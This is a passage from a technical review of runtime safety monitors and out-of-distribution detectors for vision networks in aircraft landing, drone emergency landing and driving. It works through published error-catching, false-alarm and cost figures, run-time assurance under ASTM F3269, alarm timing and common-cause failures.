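Even the 7% probably makes the detector look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 7% of familiar images wrong and every image of a new object wrong. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a detector that flags every new object and no familiar images misses 700 of the 10,700 errors, or 6.5%. If only one image in 1,000 shows a new object, as might happen in service, the same detector misses almost 99% of the errors.

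The choice of test also changes which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors across all 54 combinations of network and unusual images. The box monitor caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at flagging unusual images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares how many images of new objects each detector accepts on ImageNet, at a threshold that also accepts 95% of normal images. Softmax did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all the ordinary test images counted as normal, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

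The distinction matters for building a detector as well as for testing it. One network in the experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. If a simple box monitor's box is stretched to include these outliers, it also accepts many other errors. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before building the monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

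All these experiments used classifiers of small images, so the percentages don't apply to systems that estimate a runway's position. The argument still applies, because a wrong position estimate endangers the aircraft whether or not the image looked unusual.

### The case for rejecting unfamiliar images anyway

Engineers can measure an error rate only on images for which they know the right answer, and they have no such images of a hazard that nobody foresaw. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, accept that an unfamiliar input need not be unsafe, but point out that a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) assumes an intended domain. Outside that domain, engineers can't guarantee safety even if the network happens to work. Rejecting a desert airfield outside the domain may therefore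 be a sensible precaution, provided the aircraft has another way to land.

This argument justifies installing a check for unfamiliar images, but not treating the check's detection rate as a measure of safety. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat it that way.

A second argument for precaution is that a network can be right for the wrong reasons. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on medical images without rulers or written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that had one or the other. When they painted over these irrelevant marks and ran the classifiers again, some correct diagnoses became wrong. A monitor scored by counting errors gets credit for accepting the original diagnoses, although they may fail as soon as the marks change. Similarly, a landing network might find the right runway only because of a hangar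 beside it.

The better detector depended on the goal. On breast ultrasound images, with one of the two network architectures, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77 for spotting annotated images and 53 for spotting wrong diagnoses, while softmax had 56 and 66 respectively. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend running both kinds of detector in sequence, although this rejects more images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also assesses the two abilities together.

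The precautionary argument also requires a detector that recognises unfamiliar images, and detectors that read the network's internal values may fail to do so. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A precautionary check that reads the image directly avoids this problem, though Li and colleagues find that detectors based on models of the images themselves have other limitations.

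There are therefore reasons to include both kinds of check in a landing system. How much each check contributes to safety still depends on how many errors it catches, how many it misses and how many good outputs it rejects.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Another paper from largely the same group, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposes a separate measure for each of these. In the simplest version, every error is equally serious and every image counts once. For *n* test images,

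safety gain = errors caught / *n*

residual hazard = errors missed / *n*

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / *n*.

On the ten invented runway images from the first section, the monitor caught three errors at a threshold of 0.50, missed the taxiway and wrongly rejected the desert airfield. The safety gain is therefore 0.3, the residual hazard is 0.1 and the availability cost is 0.1.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own error rate, here 0.4, because a monitor can only change how those errors are split between the two. The sum should therefore be the same for every monitor tested on the same network and images, which makes it a useful check on published results.

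Each of the three measures is a fraction of all images, so its value depends on how often the network fails. A safety gain of 0.04 is excellent for a network with an error rate of 0.05 but poor for one with an error rate of 0.40.

### When some errors are worse than others

An error of a few pixels may be harmless close to the runway, while a rectangle around the taxiway could lead to a crash. Guerin and colleagues allow for this by replacing the counts with two scores. The safety score *S* adds up how safe the system's situation is from the moment of the image to the end of the journey. The mission score *M* adds up its progress in the same way. The measures then become averages over the test images:

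safety gain = average of *S*(network with monitor) − *S*(network alone)

residual hazard = average of *S*(perfect network) − *S*(network with monitor)

availability cost = average of *M*(network alone) − *M*(network with monitor).

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real aircraft, so engineers approximate them. One simple way is to give each error a severity between 0 and 1 and add up severities instead of errors. Suppose the missed taxiway has a severity of 1 and the three errors that the monitor caught have a severity of 0.2 each. The safety gain falls from 0.3 to 0.06, while the residual hazard stays at 0.1. The monitor therefore removes only 38% of the hazard, although it catches three of the four errors.

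Simulation goes further by showing what happens after each alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles. The car used a neural network to detect pedestrians, and a monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or the detections were implausible. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults and assessed the monitor in two ways.

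| Method of assessment | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors on individual images, with few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the car's accidents and drastically cut its driving time. Driving time fell partly because the simulation kept the car stopped for the rest of the run after a single alarm. A system that could resume driving would have lost less of it.

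False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe. Guerin and colleagues measured a safety gain of 0.805 when they counted the unsafe sites the monitor rejected, but 0.108 when they scored the site where the drone would land. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was, possibly onto a road. For some images the monitor therefore made the outcome worse. False alarms can also reduce safety in the steering system that guides an aircraft after touchdown, since losing that system's output can be catastrophic.

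Accounting for the severity of errors can change how monitors rank. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested several monitors for a network that detects vehicles and other objects on the road. The first test counted every missed object, and the second counted only missed vehicles that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead. A monitor based on a small neural network had one of the lowest safety gains in the first test and the highest in the second. It achieved the highest gain by unnecessarily rejecting 77% of all images, compared with 5% in the first test, so it had presumably been retrained or reset in between.

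The second ranking is based on very little data. The published rates imply only about 13 hazardous errors, of which the neural-network monitor caught about 11. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 10. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather, lighting and image quality, raised few false alarms but caught none of the hazardous errors. They nevertheless conclude that it protects the system without sacrificing availability. In their results, the sum of safety gain and residual hazard also differs between monitors, which suggests that they didn't evaluate all the monitors on the same images.

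### Three monitors on 2,212 runway images

Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on these measures, applied the simple version to runway detection. Their study gives the most direct evidence of what different kinds of monitor add to a landing system.

After removing the LARD training images outside the landing cone, they split the rest by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. A random split would have put near-copies of the same view in both groups and made the network look better than it was. They started from a pretrained YOLOv5-n and trained it for 20 more rounds.

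The test set was the 2,212 synthetic images in LARD's test collection, each with exactly one runway. It excluded the real footage because the network had trained only on synthetic images. The network found 78.1% of the runways accurately enough to count, and 86.9% of the rectangles it drew were correct. Counting every image with a missed runway or a wrong rectangle as an error gives the error rate of 20.2%.

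The three monitors ran in series. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone, the second checked four simple properties of the image, and the third, a box monitor, read values from the last layer before the network's output. Dario and colleagues call them the ODD, OOD and OMS monitors, after the kind of threat each one targets. The figures are percentages of all 2,212 images.

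| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Cone check (ODD) | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image check (OOD) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Box monitor (OMS) | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Cone and image checks | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Cone check and box monitor | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Image check and box monitor | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

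With all three in use, the system caught 9.7 of the 20.2 percentage points of error, just under half. It also rejected images that the network had handled correctly. These made up 31.1% of all images, or about three false alarms for every error caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

The cone check's false alarms reflect the choice of test images in LARD more than how the check would behave in flight. The check rejected 20.5% of the test images because they lay outside the landing cone, as intended. The network made errors on 22% of those images and on about 20% of the images inside the cone, so being outside it hardly affected the network's accuracy. An aircraft on a normal approach would rarely leave the cone, so most of these false alarms would disappear.

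### Comparison with random rejection

Catching half the errors sounds like a large improvement, but the system also rejected 40.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues do not report the error rate among the images that remain, which is what matters to a pilot who receives an output without an alarm. It follows from their figures. All three monitors together accept 59.2% of the images, and 10.5% of all images are errors among them, so the error rate is

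10.5 / 59.2 = 17.7%.

Without any monitor it was 20.2%. The monitors roughly halved the number of wrong outputs reaching the aircraft, mostly by letting fewer outputs through. An output that passed all the checks was only slightly more trustworthy than one that had passed none.

Comparing the monitor with random rejection separates the two effects. On average, a monitor that rejects images at random catches errors in a fraction of all images equal to its rejection rate multiplied by the network's error rate. These figures are also calculated from the published results.

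| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Expected from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone check | 20.5% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Image check | 19.1% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Box monitor | 10.6% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7 | 8.2 |

On ordinary images, the image check was practically no better than rejecting the same number at random. It caught about 91 errors, compared with about 85 expected by chance, and such a small difference could easily be luck. The box monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as expected by chance, with about half as many rejections as the image check.

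The image check also added no measurable benefit to the cone check and the box monitor. With it, the system rejected another 13.1% of all images. Of these, 17.6% were errors (2.3% of all images), the same error rate as among the images the system had accepted without it.

When the combined safety gain of several monitors is close to the sum of their separate gains, the monitors are rejecting different images, but those images may not be worth rejecting. Dario and colleagues take a combined gain of 9.7 points, against a sum of 12.7, as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Three unrelated random monitors with the same rejection rates would come even closer to their sum, with a combined gain of 8.6 points against 10.1.

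Few papers compare their monitor with random rejection, though this only requires multiplying the rejection rate by the model's error rate. In one example from Guerin and colleagues, a monitor read the internal features of an image classifier that made errors on 32.5% of the test images. The monitor rejected 22.8% of the images and caught 7.4 percentage points of error, the same as random rejection would achieve. Salvi and colleagues did include a random monitor, which rejected 44% of the driving images and caught 20 points of error, while a decision tree rejected 40% and caught 19.

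### Corrupted images

Ordinary images are a hard test for the image check because few of them are damaged or unusual, which is what it is meant to detect. So Dario and colleagues corrupted the same 2,212 images in five ways: added brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and Gaussian noise. They applied each corruption at three levels, producing 15 test sets with 33,180 images in total. They left out the cone check because the corruptions don't affect the aircraft's recorded position. The table gives some of the results, again as percentages of all images in each set.

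| Test images | Network errors | Image check: errors caught | Image check: correct outputs rejected | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Strong added brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
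| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

The image check now looks far better than the box monitor, because it caught every error under strong noise and strong brightness, where the network failed on most images. But the check also rejected nearly every image under even mild noise, so a slightly noisy camera would leave the aircraft without guidance for the whole approach.

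Within each corrupted set, the image check still could not distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. In medium fog it rejected 78.6% of the images and caught 19.9 percentage points of error, while rejecting the same share at random would have caught 20.5. With medium frosted-glass blur it also did slightly worse than chance. The check is useful only for separating corrupted images from ordinary ones, which helps when the network does much worse on the corrupted ones.

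If 5% of images have strong noise and the rest are ordinary, the image check rejects 23% of all images and catches 8.0 points of error, compared with 5.4 for random rejection. On ordinary images alone, its advantage over random rejection was only 0.2 points.

The box monitor, by contrast, separated correct outputs from wrong ones well on ordinary images, but under strong noise it caught 4.7 points of error where random rejection would have caught 10.8. On those noisy images, it was therefore more likely to reject a correct output than a wrong one. Dario and colleagues reasonably recommend filtering out badly damaged images before they reach such a monitor.

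They also accept the image check's many false alarms on corrupted images because they consider such images fairly rare in practice. How rare they are depends on the corruption and on where the aircraft flies. Strong sensor noise may affect one flight in many thousands, but low sun can affect every evening approach to a west-facing runway.

### How the better choice can reverse

The image check and the box monitor each win under some conditions, so an engineer who has room for only one needs to know how common each hazard is and how much a false alarm costs. A simple way to combine these is to count the cost in missed errors:

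cost = errors missed + *k* × correct outputs rejected,

where *k* is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. The table below applies this formula to the results of Dario and colleagues. The mixtures and values of *k* are invented, and each cost is per 1,000 images.

| Images met in service | *k* | Image check | Box monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% ordinary, 1% strongly brightened | 0.1 | 175 | 171 | 206 |
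| 90% ordinary, 10% strongly brightened | 0.1 | 162 | 193 | 242 |
| 90% ordinary, 10% medium frosted-glass blur | 0.1 | 192 | 185 | 220 |
| 99% ordinary, 1% strongly brightened | 1 | 312 | 231 | 206 |
| 90% ordinary, 10% strongly brightened | 1 | 319 | 255 | 242 |
| 90% ordinary, 10% medium frosted-glass blur | 1 | 326 | 249 | 220 |

In the second row, for example, the image check misses 145 errors and raises about 175 false alarms. Counting each false alarm as a tenth of a missed error gives a weighted total of about 162. The box monitor misses 186 errors and raises 69 false alarms, for a weighted total of 193.

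If a false alarm is considered a tenth as bad as a miss, the box monitor is slightly better when 1% of images are too bright, but the image check is clearly better when 10% are. If 10% of images have frosted-glass blur instead, the box monitor is better. An average over all 15 corruptions would hide these changes in ranking because it weights every hazard as if it were equally common.

When a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, having no monitor does the least harm in all three mixtures. A monitor then helps only if the errors it catches outnumber its false alarms, and neither of these monitors achieves that here. On ordinary images, the three monitors together are also worth having only if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. A miss might be far more harmful than that when wrong guidance could fly an aircraft into the ground, but it might not be when the guidance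 is for steering after touchdown.

*RESCUE* (2026) compared monitors for robots by how accurately they predicted failure and by the cost, measured in simulation, of acting on their alarms. The two methods could disagree about which monitor was best. On the main tests, where the robots were already competent, the evidence did not show that any real monitor cost less than never intervening. In five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the threshold with the best expected cost was so high that the monitor raised no alarms on new data. These results do not prove that the monitors caused harm, but a comparison based on AUROC alone would not have revealed that their benefit was unproven.

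The cost formula is greatly simplified, because it treats every miss as equally serious and every image as independent, whereas a landing system combines many images over an approach. It is still useful when the engineer doesn't know how common a hazard will be, because she can calculate the frequency at which the better choice of monitor changes. With *k* = 0.1, the image check has a lower cost than the box monitor once more than about 2% of images are strongly brightened. She then only has to judge whether her aircraft will meet more overexposure than that, which is much easier than estimating the exact frequency.

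## What the aircraft does when the monitor raises an alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what the aircraft does next. Discarding one camera image does almost no harm, but cutting off steering data while the aircraft is rolling along a runway could be catastrophic. A correct alarm about wrong guidance prevents an accident only if the aircraft has something safer to do and enough time to do it.

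### From discarding an image to ending the flight

The mildest response is to ignore the suspicious image and keep estimating the position from earlier images and the aircraft's motion sensors. This works only briefly, because the sensors' errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*bt*². If *b* is 0.05 m/s², the position error is 2.5 centimetres after one second, 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

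He, Schumann and Yu give examples of limits on such gaps in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, where a simulated aircraft steers along a runway by camera. One monitor rule can allow implausible outputs that last less than two seconds, and another can limit these to three within 20 seconds.

If the bad images continue, the aircraft can switch to a conventional sensor or controller, such as the radio beams of an instrument landing system. This backup has to be working when the monitor raises the alarm. An operator who installed the camera because satellite navigation is unreliable at some airfields cannot rely on it as the backup at those airfields.

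A third option is to alert the pilot. Torens and colleagues propose a warning light for their landing-site monitor, with a count of the images rejected during the whole flight and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can look for people on the landing site without the network. But fog that causes the network to fail may also prevent the pilot from seeing anything useful.

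The aircraft can also go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. This helps if the cause is temporary, such as sun glare, but dirt on the lens would set off the alarm again on the next approach. The aircraft therefore also needs fuel and another way to land. An air taxi has more choices. Torens and colleagues suggest that it could hover and look again, or fly to another landing site.

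The last resort is to end the flight. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a DLR design for a cargo drone that terminates its own flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it never flies over a town. This is acceptable only when nobody is on board and few people are below.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use a component nobody can fully verify, by pairing it with a simpler backup. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to work on control systems in the late 1990s, and to the idea of using simplicity to control complexity. The main aviation standard for it is ASTM F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced one from 2017. The committee wrote it for drones but expects parts of it to suit crewed aircraft.

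In a landing system, the design would work as follows.

1. The network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image. ASTM calls it the complex function, a term for any component that engineers have not developed by accepted aerospace methods.
2. An input manager checks the incoming data, including the network's output. It removes impossible values and compares independent measurements with each other.
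3. The safety monitor compares the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both with a trigger threshold.
4. If the threshold is exceeded, the monitor selects a backup, which ASTM calls a recovery function, and sets a switch to use it.
5. The backup controls the aircraft, for example by flying a go-around.
6. The monitor may return control to the network once the network behaves acceptably again.

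The trigger threshold is set inside the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, so that the backup has room to recover the aircraft. If an aircraft drifts sideways at 2 metres per second and recovery takes 3 seconds, the threshold has to be at least 6 metres inside the bounds.

Watching the aircraft's behaviour, rather than the image, can reveal a wrong position whatever the cause, including an error in the runway database. However, it needs a second measurement of position and raises the alarm only after the aircraft has started to go wrong. A detector that checks the image or the network's internal values can react earlier. ASTM allows a monitor to combine several such checks, as long as one component resolves any conflict between them.

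The design protects the aircraft only where a monitor and a backup both work. ASTM writes this as

*D*(RTA) = *D*(RF) ∩ *D*(M),

where *D*(RF) is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and *D*(M) is the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor works at any height in daylight, and the only backup is a go-around that is safe above 30 metres. The protection then ends at 30 metres. Below that, the engineer must add another backup or stop using the network.

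Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture meant to keep unexpected behavior in a learned component from affecting safety. This works only if the monitor detects that behavior, so the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup instead of the network. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, both must meet the assurance level that the network's task requires, which is level A, the strictest, for the most safety-critical tasks.

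Most detectors in the research literature are harder to verify than a landing-cone check, which is a few lines of code that engineers can verify completely. A box monitor is nearly as simple, but it compares values from inside an unverified network with ranges learned from data. The input manager can confirm that these values are valid numbers, but not that they represent a runway.

Switching abruptly to the backup could also jerk the controls if, for example, the network places the aircraft 8 metres left of the centreline and the backup places it 2 metres right. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jumps and recommends that they prevent rapid switching back and forth. One way to prevent rapid switching is to use two thresholds. The monitor might raise the alarm at a score of 0.50 but return control to the network only after the score has stayed below 0.40 for ten seconds.

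Torens and colleagues ask whether the network should ever regain control after an alarm. Excluding it permanently is simpler, but a single false alarm then removes the guidance for the rest of the approach, which lowers availability.

### The time budget

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. For a landing system, this gives the condition

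*t*(image) + *t*(computing) + *t*(confirmation) + *t*(switching) + *t*(pilot) + *t*(manoeuvre) < *t*(available).

The table applies it to an aircraft descending at 3 degrees and 120 knots, which loses about 3.2 metres of height per second. The times are invented. The camera takes 15 images a second, and the monitor raises the alarm after three suspicious images.

| Step | Automatic go-around | Go-around by the pilot |
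|---|---|---|
| Camera takes and transfers the image | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Network and detector process it | 0.07 s | 0.07 s |
| Two more suspicious images arrive | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| System switches to the backup or shows a warning | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Pilot notices and decides | None | 5.00 s |
| Aircraft stops descending | 3.00 s | 3.00 s |
| Total | 3.35 s | 8.35 s |

If the descent slows steadily during the last step, the aircraft loses about 6 metres of height in the automatic case and 22 metres with the pilot. Both losses would be larger if wrong guidance had already steepened the descent. The pilot's reaction and the aircraft's response take up most of the time, so making a fast detector slightly faster gains little.

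A slow detector can reduce the rate at which the aircraft processes images. Airborne computers have limited power, cooling and weight, and the detector often shares a processor with the network. DLR replaced a Raspberry Pi and a small accelerator on its drone with a much more powerful NVIDIA Jetson Orin, on which the network handled up to 15 images a second. If a detector on the same processor took as long as the network, the rate would fall to 7.5 images a second, and the wait for two more images would double.

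Some detectors are too slow to use during a landing. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tested monitors that check possible landing sites for a drone. A check that ran the network once more on each site added 0.5 to 2.6 seconds per image on average. Versions with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeated the calculation ten times, added 24 to 47 seconds. An aircraft on approach at 120 knots covers more than two kilometres in 35 seconds, which is near the middle of that range.

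### Waiting for three frames out of five

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that no single wrong prediction leads directly to disaster in a well-designed system, and that persistent errors are more dangerous. They therefore propose checking the recent past and the current trend as well as the present output.

A common way to do this is to raise the alarm only if the detector flags at least three of the last five frames. If it flags each frame with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm in a given group of five is

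10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Frames flagged | Groups of five that cause an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame falls to about 1 in 100,000. At 30 frames a second, that reduces false alarms from 1,080 an hour to about one.

The same arithmetic applies to real errors, so the rule helps a detector that flags most wrong outputs but hurts one that flags fewer than half. The box monitor of Dario and colleagues caught about 20% of the runway network's errors on ordinary images, and the rule would cut that to about 6% for any group of five images. The monitor has more chances to catch a long failure, unless the detector misses the same problem every time.

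The frames are not independent, because at 120 knots the aircraft moves only two metres between them. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of normal frames overall, but after each flagged frame it has a 90% chance of flagging the next. The flags then come in about 108 runs an hour, averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 81% last at least three frames, which makes about 87 false alarms an hour instead of one.

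The engineer can get more independent evidence by comparing frames further apart, but this delays the alarm. If the detector flags every frame from the start of a failure, the alarm comes on the third frame. That is 0.07 seconds after the first at 30 frames a second, but 2 seconds after it with frames one second apart, or about 6 metres of height in the example above. Running the complete rule on recorded approaches and counting the alarms is a more reliable way to choose the spacing than using the formula, which can be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred.

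### Looking for people on a landing site

The DLR drone is the closest example to a monitored landing system that has flown. Its network, a small object detector called YOLOv7-tiny, was used to look for people on landing sites at Cochstedt airport in Germany, where mannequins stood in for people. One monitor checked height, speed, camera angle and position against the ODD, and a second checked simple properties of the image. A software switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if both checks passed.

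Torens and colleagues made 12 flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On six of the flights, they deliberately flew the drone outside the ODD, for example too high or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images and compared the network's results with and without the images taken outside the ODD.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
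| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

The limits of the ODD clearly separate conditions in which the network works well from those in which it doesn't. The size of the improvement is less informative, because it depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the limits. An air taxi that normally stays inside its ODD would benefit much less.

Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and an ODD check cannot flag those misses. Torens and colleagues point out that the drone could hover for a few seconds and examine the site many times. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all of five images would be about 1 in 27,000, but a person standing in deep shadow may be invisible in all five.

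In the test, Torens and colleagues had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so an alarm changed a ground operator's display but not the drone's flight. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta describe follow-up work that simulates rain, snow, fog and changing daylight to test ODD monitoring and refine the limits.

### Choosing where a failing drone comes down

The study by Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet does include a response, but tests it only on recorded images. In the study, a drone has to land in a city after a failure, and by default it descends by parachute on the spot. The proposed system instead labels every part of a camera image as road, building, vegetation and so on, then ranks possible landing sites. A monitor checks the sites in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone uses the parachute.

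The simplest monitor examines each landing site again at full resolution, using the same network. Every site has a hazard score from 0 to 1, and any site containing a road, car or building scores 1. The table shows how much the network and this monitor reduced the average hazard score on 70 test images.

| Images | Reduction by the network, compared with the parachute | Further reduction by the monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected |
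|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.50 | 0.14 | 82% | 11% |
| Changed brightness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 86% | 17% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.10 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.03 | 94% | 51% |

Most of the improvement came from having a better option than the parachute, rather than from the monitor. The drone's response also mattered under motion blur, where the monitor rejected 94% of the unsafe sites, its highest share in the table, but reduced the hazard least. It also rejected half of the safe sites, which left the drone with worse sites or the parachute.

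Adding Monte Carlo dropout barely changed the results, despite the long delay. All the damage to the images was artificial, and the hazard scores are based on the researchers' judgement of how dangerous each kind of ground is. The figures are therefore useful for ranking the options, but not for predicting how many accidents the monitor would prevent.

### Steering along the centreline

He, Schumann and Yu designed their monitor for a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline and which way it points. They first used a flight simulator to look for conditions in which the network fails. The network reliably kept the aircraft within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images from earlier in the day were darker than the training images, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the picture.

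They also placed a black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In many positions the square did no harm, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the network fail. To avoid many needless alarms, their monitor compares the position of any dirt with a map of these sensitive areas and raises an alarm only if the overlap is large and persistent.

An alarm can switch the aircraft to a simple estimate based on its speed and direction, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. The monitor typically updates either once or ten times a second. At one update a second, a 3-of-5 rule would take at least 2 seconds to respond.

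The sensitivity map is specific to one trained network, so engineers would have to make a new one after retraining. The paper demonstrates the design but does not report how many failures the complete monitor catches or how often it raises a false alarm. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the analysis to the objectives in EASA's guidance.

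### No known certified aircraft with a learned monitor

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any certified aircraft uses a learned monitor. A manufacturer could have one without publishing the details, but the documented systems are either conventional or experimental.

Run-time assurance itself is already in use. ASTM gives the example of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. The component it guards against is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. It uses the aircraft's motion and the terrain to decide when to take control.

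Automatic landing is certified too. The FAA approved Garmin Autoland for another aircraft, the Epic E1000 AX, on 30 September (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*). Autoland navigates by satellite, so its approval is not a precedent for a camera-based neural network with a learned monitor.

Learned components are moving into flight tests. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports that Dassault has flown two AI cockpit algorithms on the Rafale, looking ahead to a version planned for the 2030s. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports demonstrations of cockpit AI in Cologne. Neither article is evidence that a learned monitor has been certified.

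### When the network and the monitor fail together

A monitor may detect most errors and still fail when the aircraft depends on it. The invented example below uses 100,000 images, 1% of which show thick haze.

| Weather | Images | Network errors | Errors missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99,000 | 99 | 5 |
| Haze | 1,000 | 400 | 320 |
| Total | 100,000 | 499 | 325 |

The monitor misses 65% of errors, although a test in clear weather would suggest that it misses 5%. Most errors occur in haze, where the monitor also works badly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The emergency-landing drone had a milder case in fog, where the network chose worse sites and the share of unsafe sites that the monitor rejected fell from 82% to 66%. Brightness changes and motion blur raised that share, so engineers have to test each hazard separately.

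A camera fault can make the network and an image check fail together. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same clear picture of a runway, both may accept every frame. Comparing the pictures with the aircraft's motion would reveal the fault, because the runway should look larger as the aircraft approaches.

Shared training data is harder to deal with. If nobody collected images of a certain runway layout, the network may misread it, and the detector may have no suitable examples to compare it with. Independent data helps only if it includes conditions missing from the original data.

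As described earlier, detectors that read the network's own features share its blind spots. The drone's full-resolution check has a similar weakness because it runs the same network again. The extra detail can correct an error caused by a blurred patch, but it can't make the network recognise a kind of object it never learned.

One of Kaakai and Raffi's principles for industrial monitors is to avoid such shared failures. For a landing system, a check against a different sensor is usually the strongest protection. DLR's ODD monitor is partly independent of the network because it uses position and motion data, but DLR's image monitor relies on the same camera as the network. Both monitors also ran on the same computer as the network, so a single hardware fault could have disabled all three. Torens and colleagues say they left out the independent hardware a certified system would need.

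The backup needs the same scrutiny, because the conditions that caused the alarm may affect it too. A second camera is a poor replacement for one blinded by fog, and a pilot who also cannot see the runway may need instruments to land.

### Frequent alarms and the pilot

At the rate calculated above for correlated frames, a pilot would get about two false alarms on every 90-second approach, compared with about one every 38 approaches if the frames were independent. A pilot who hears two false alarms per landing has good reason to doubt the next alarm, and may respond late even when it is correct, or switch the monitor off.

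None of the aviation studies above measured this effect. The light and counter proposed by Torens and colleagues are sensible because they let a pilot distinguish one rejected image from a continuing problem. They also suggest several warning levels as the aircraft approaches the limits of the ODD, to give the pilot time to prepare. But the counter requires attention during landing, when the pilot has little to spare, and they do not report testing it with pilots.

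A monitor can raise false alarms far more often than is acceptable, as Kaakai and Raffi's example from a car factory shows. Their checks for blur and poor brightness in photographs of welds caught 90 to 100% of the seriously degraded images, but 21 to 32% of the alarms were false. A factory can ask someone to inspect the weld again. On an approach, the response to an alarm is often a go-around, which burns extra fuel and adds work for the crew and air traffic control.

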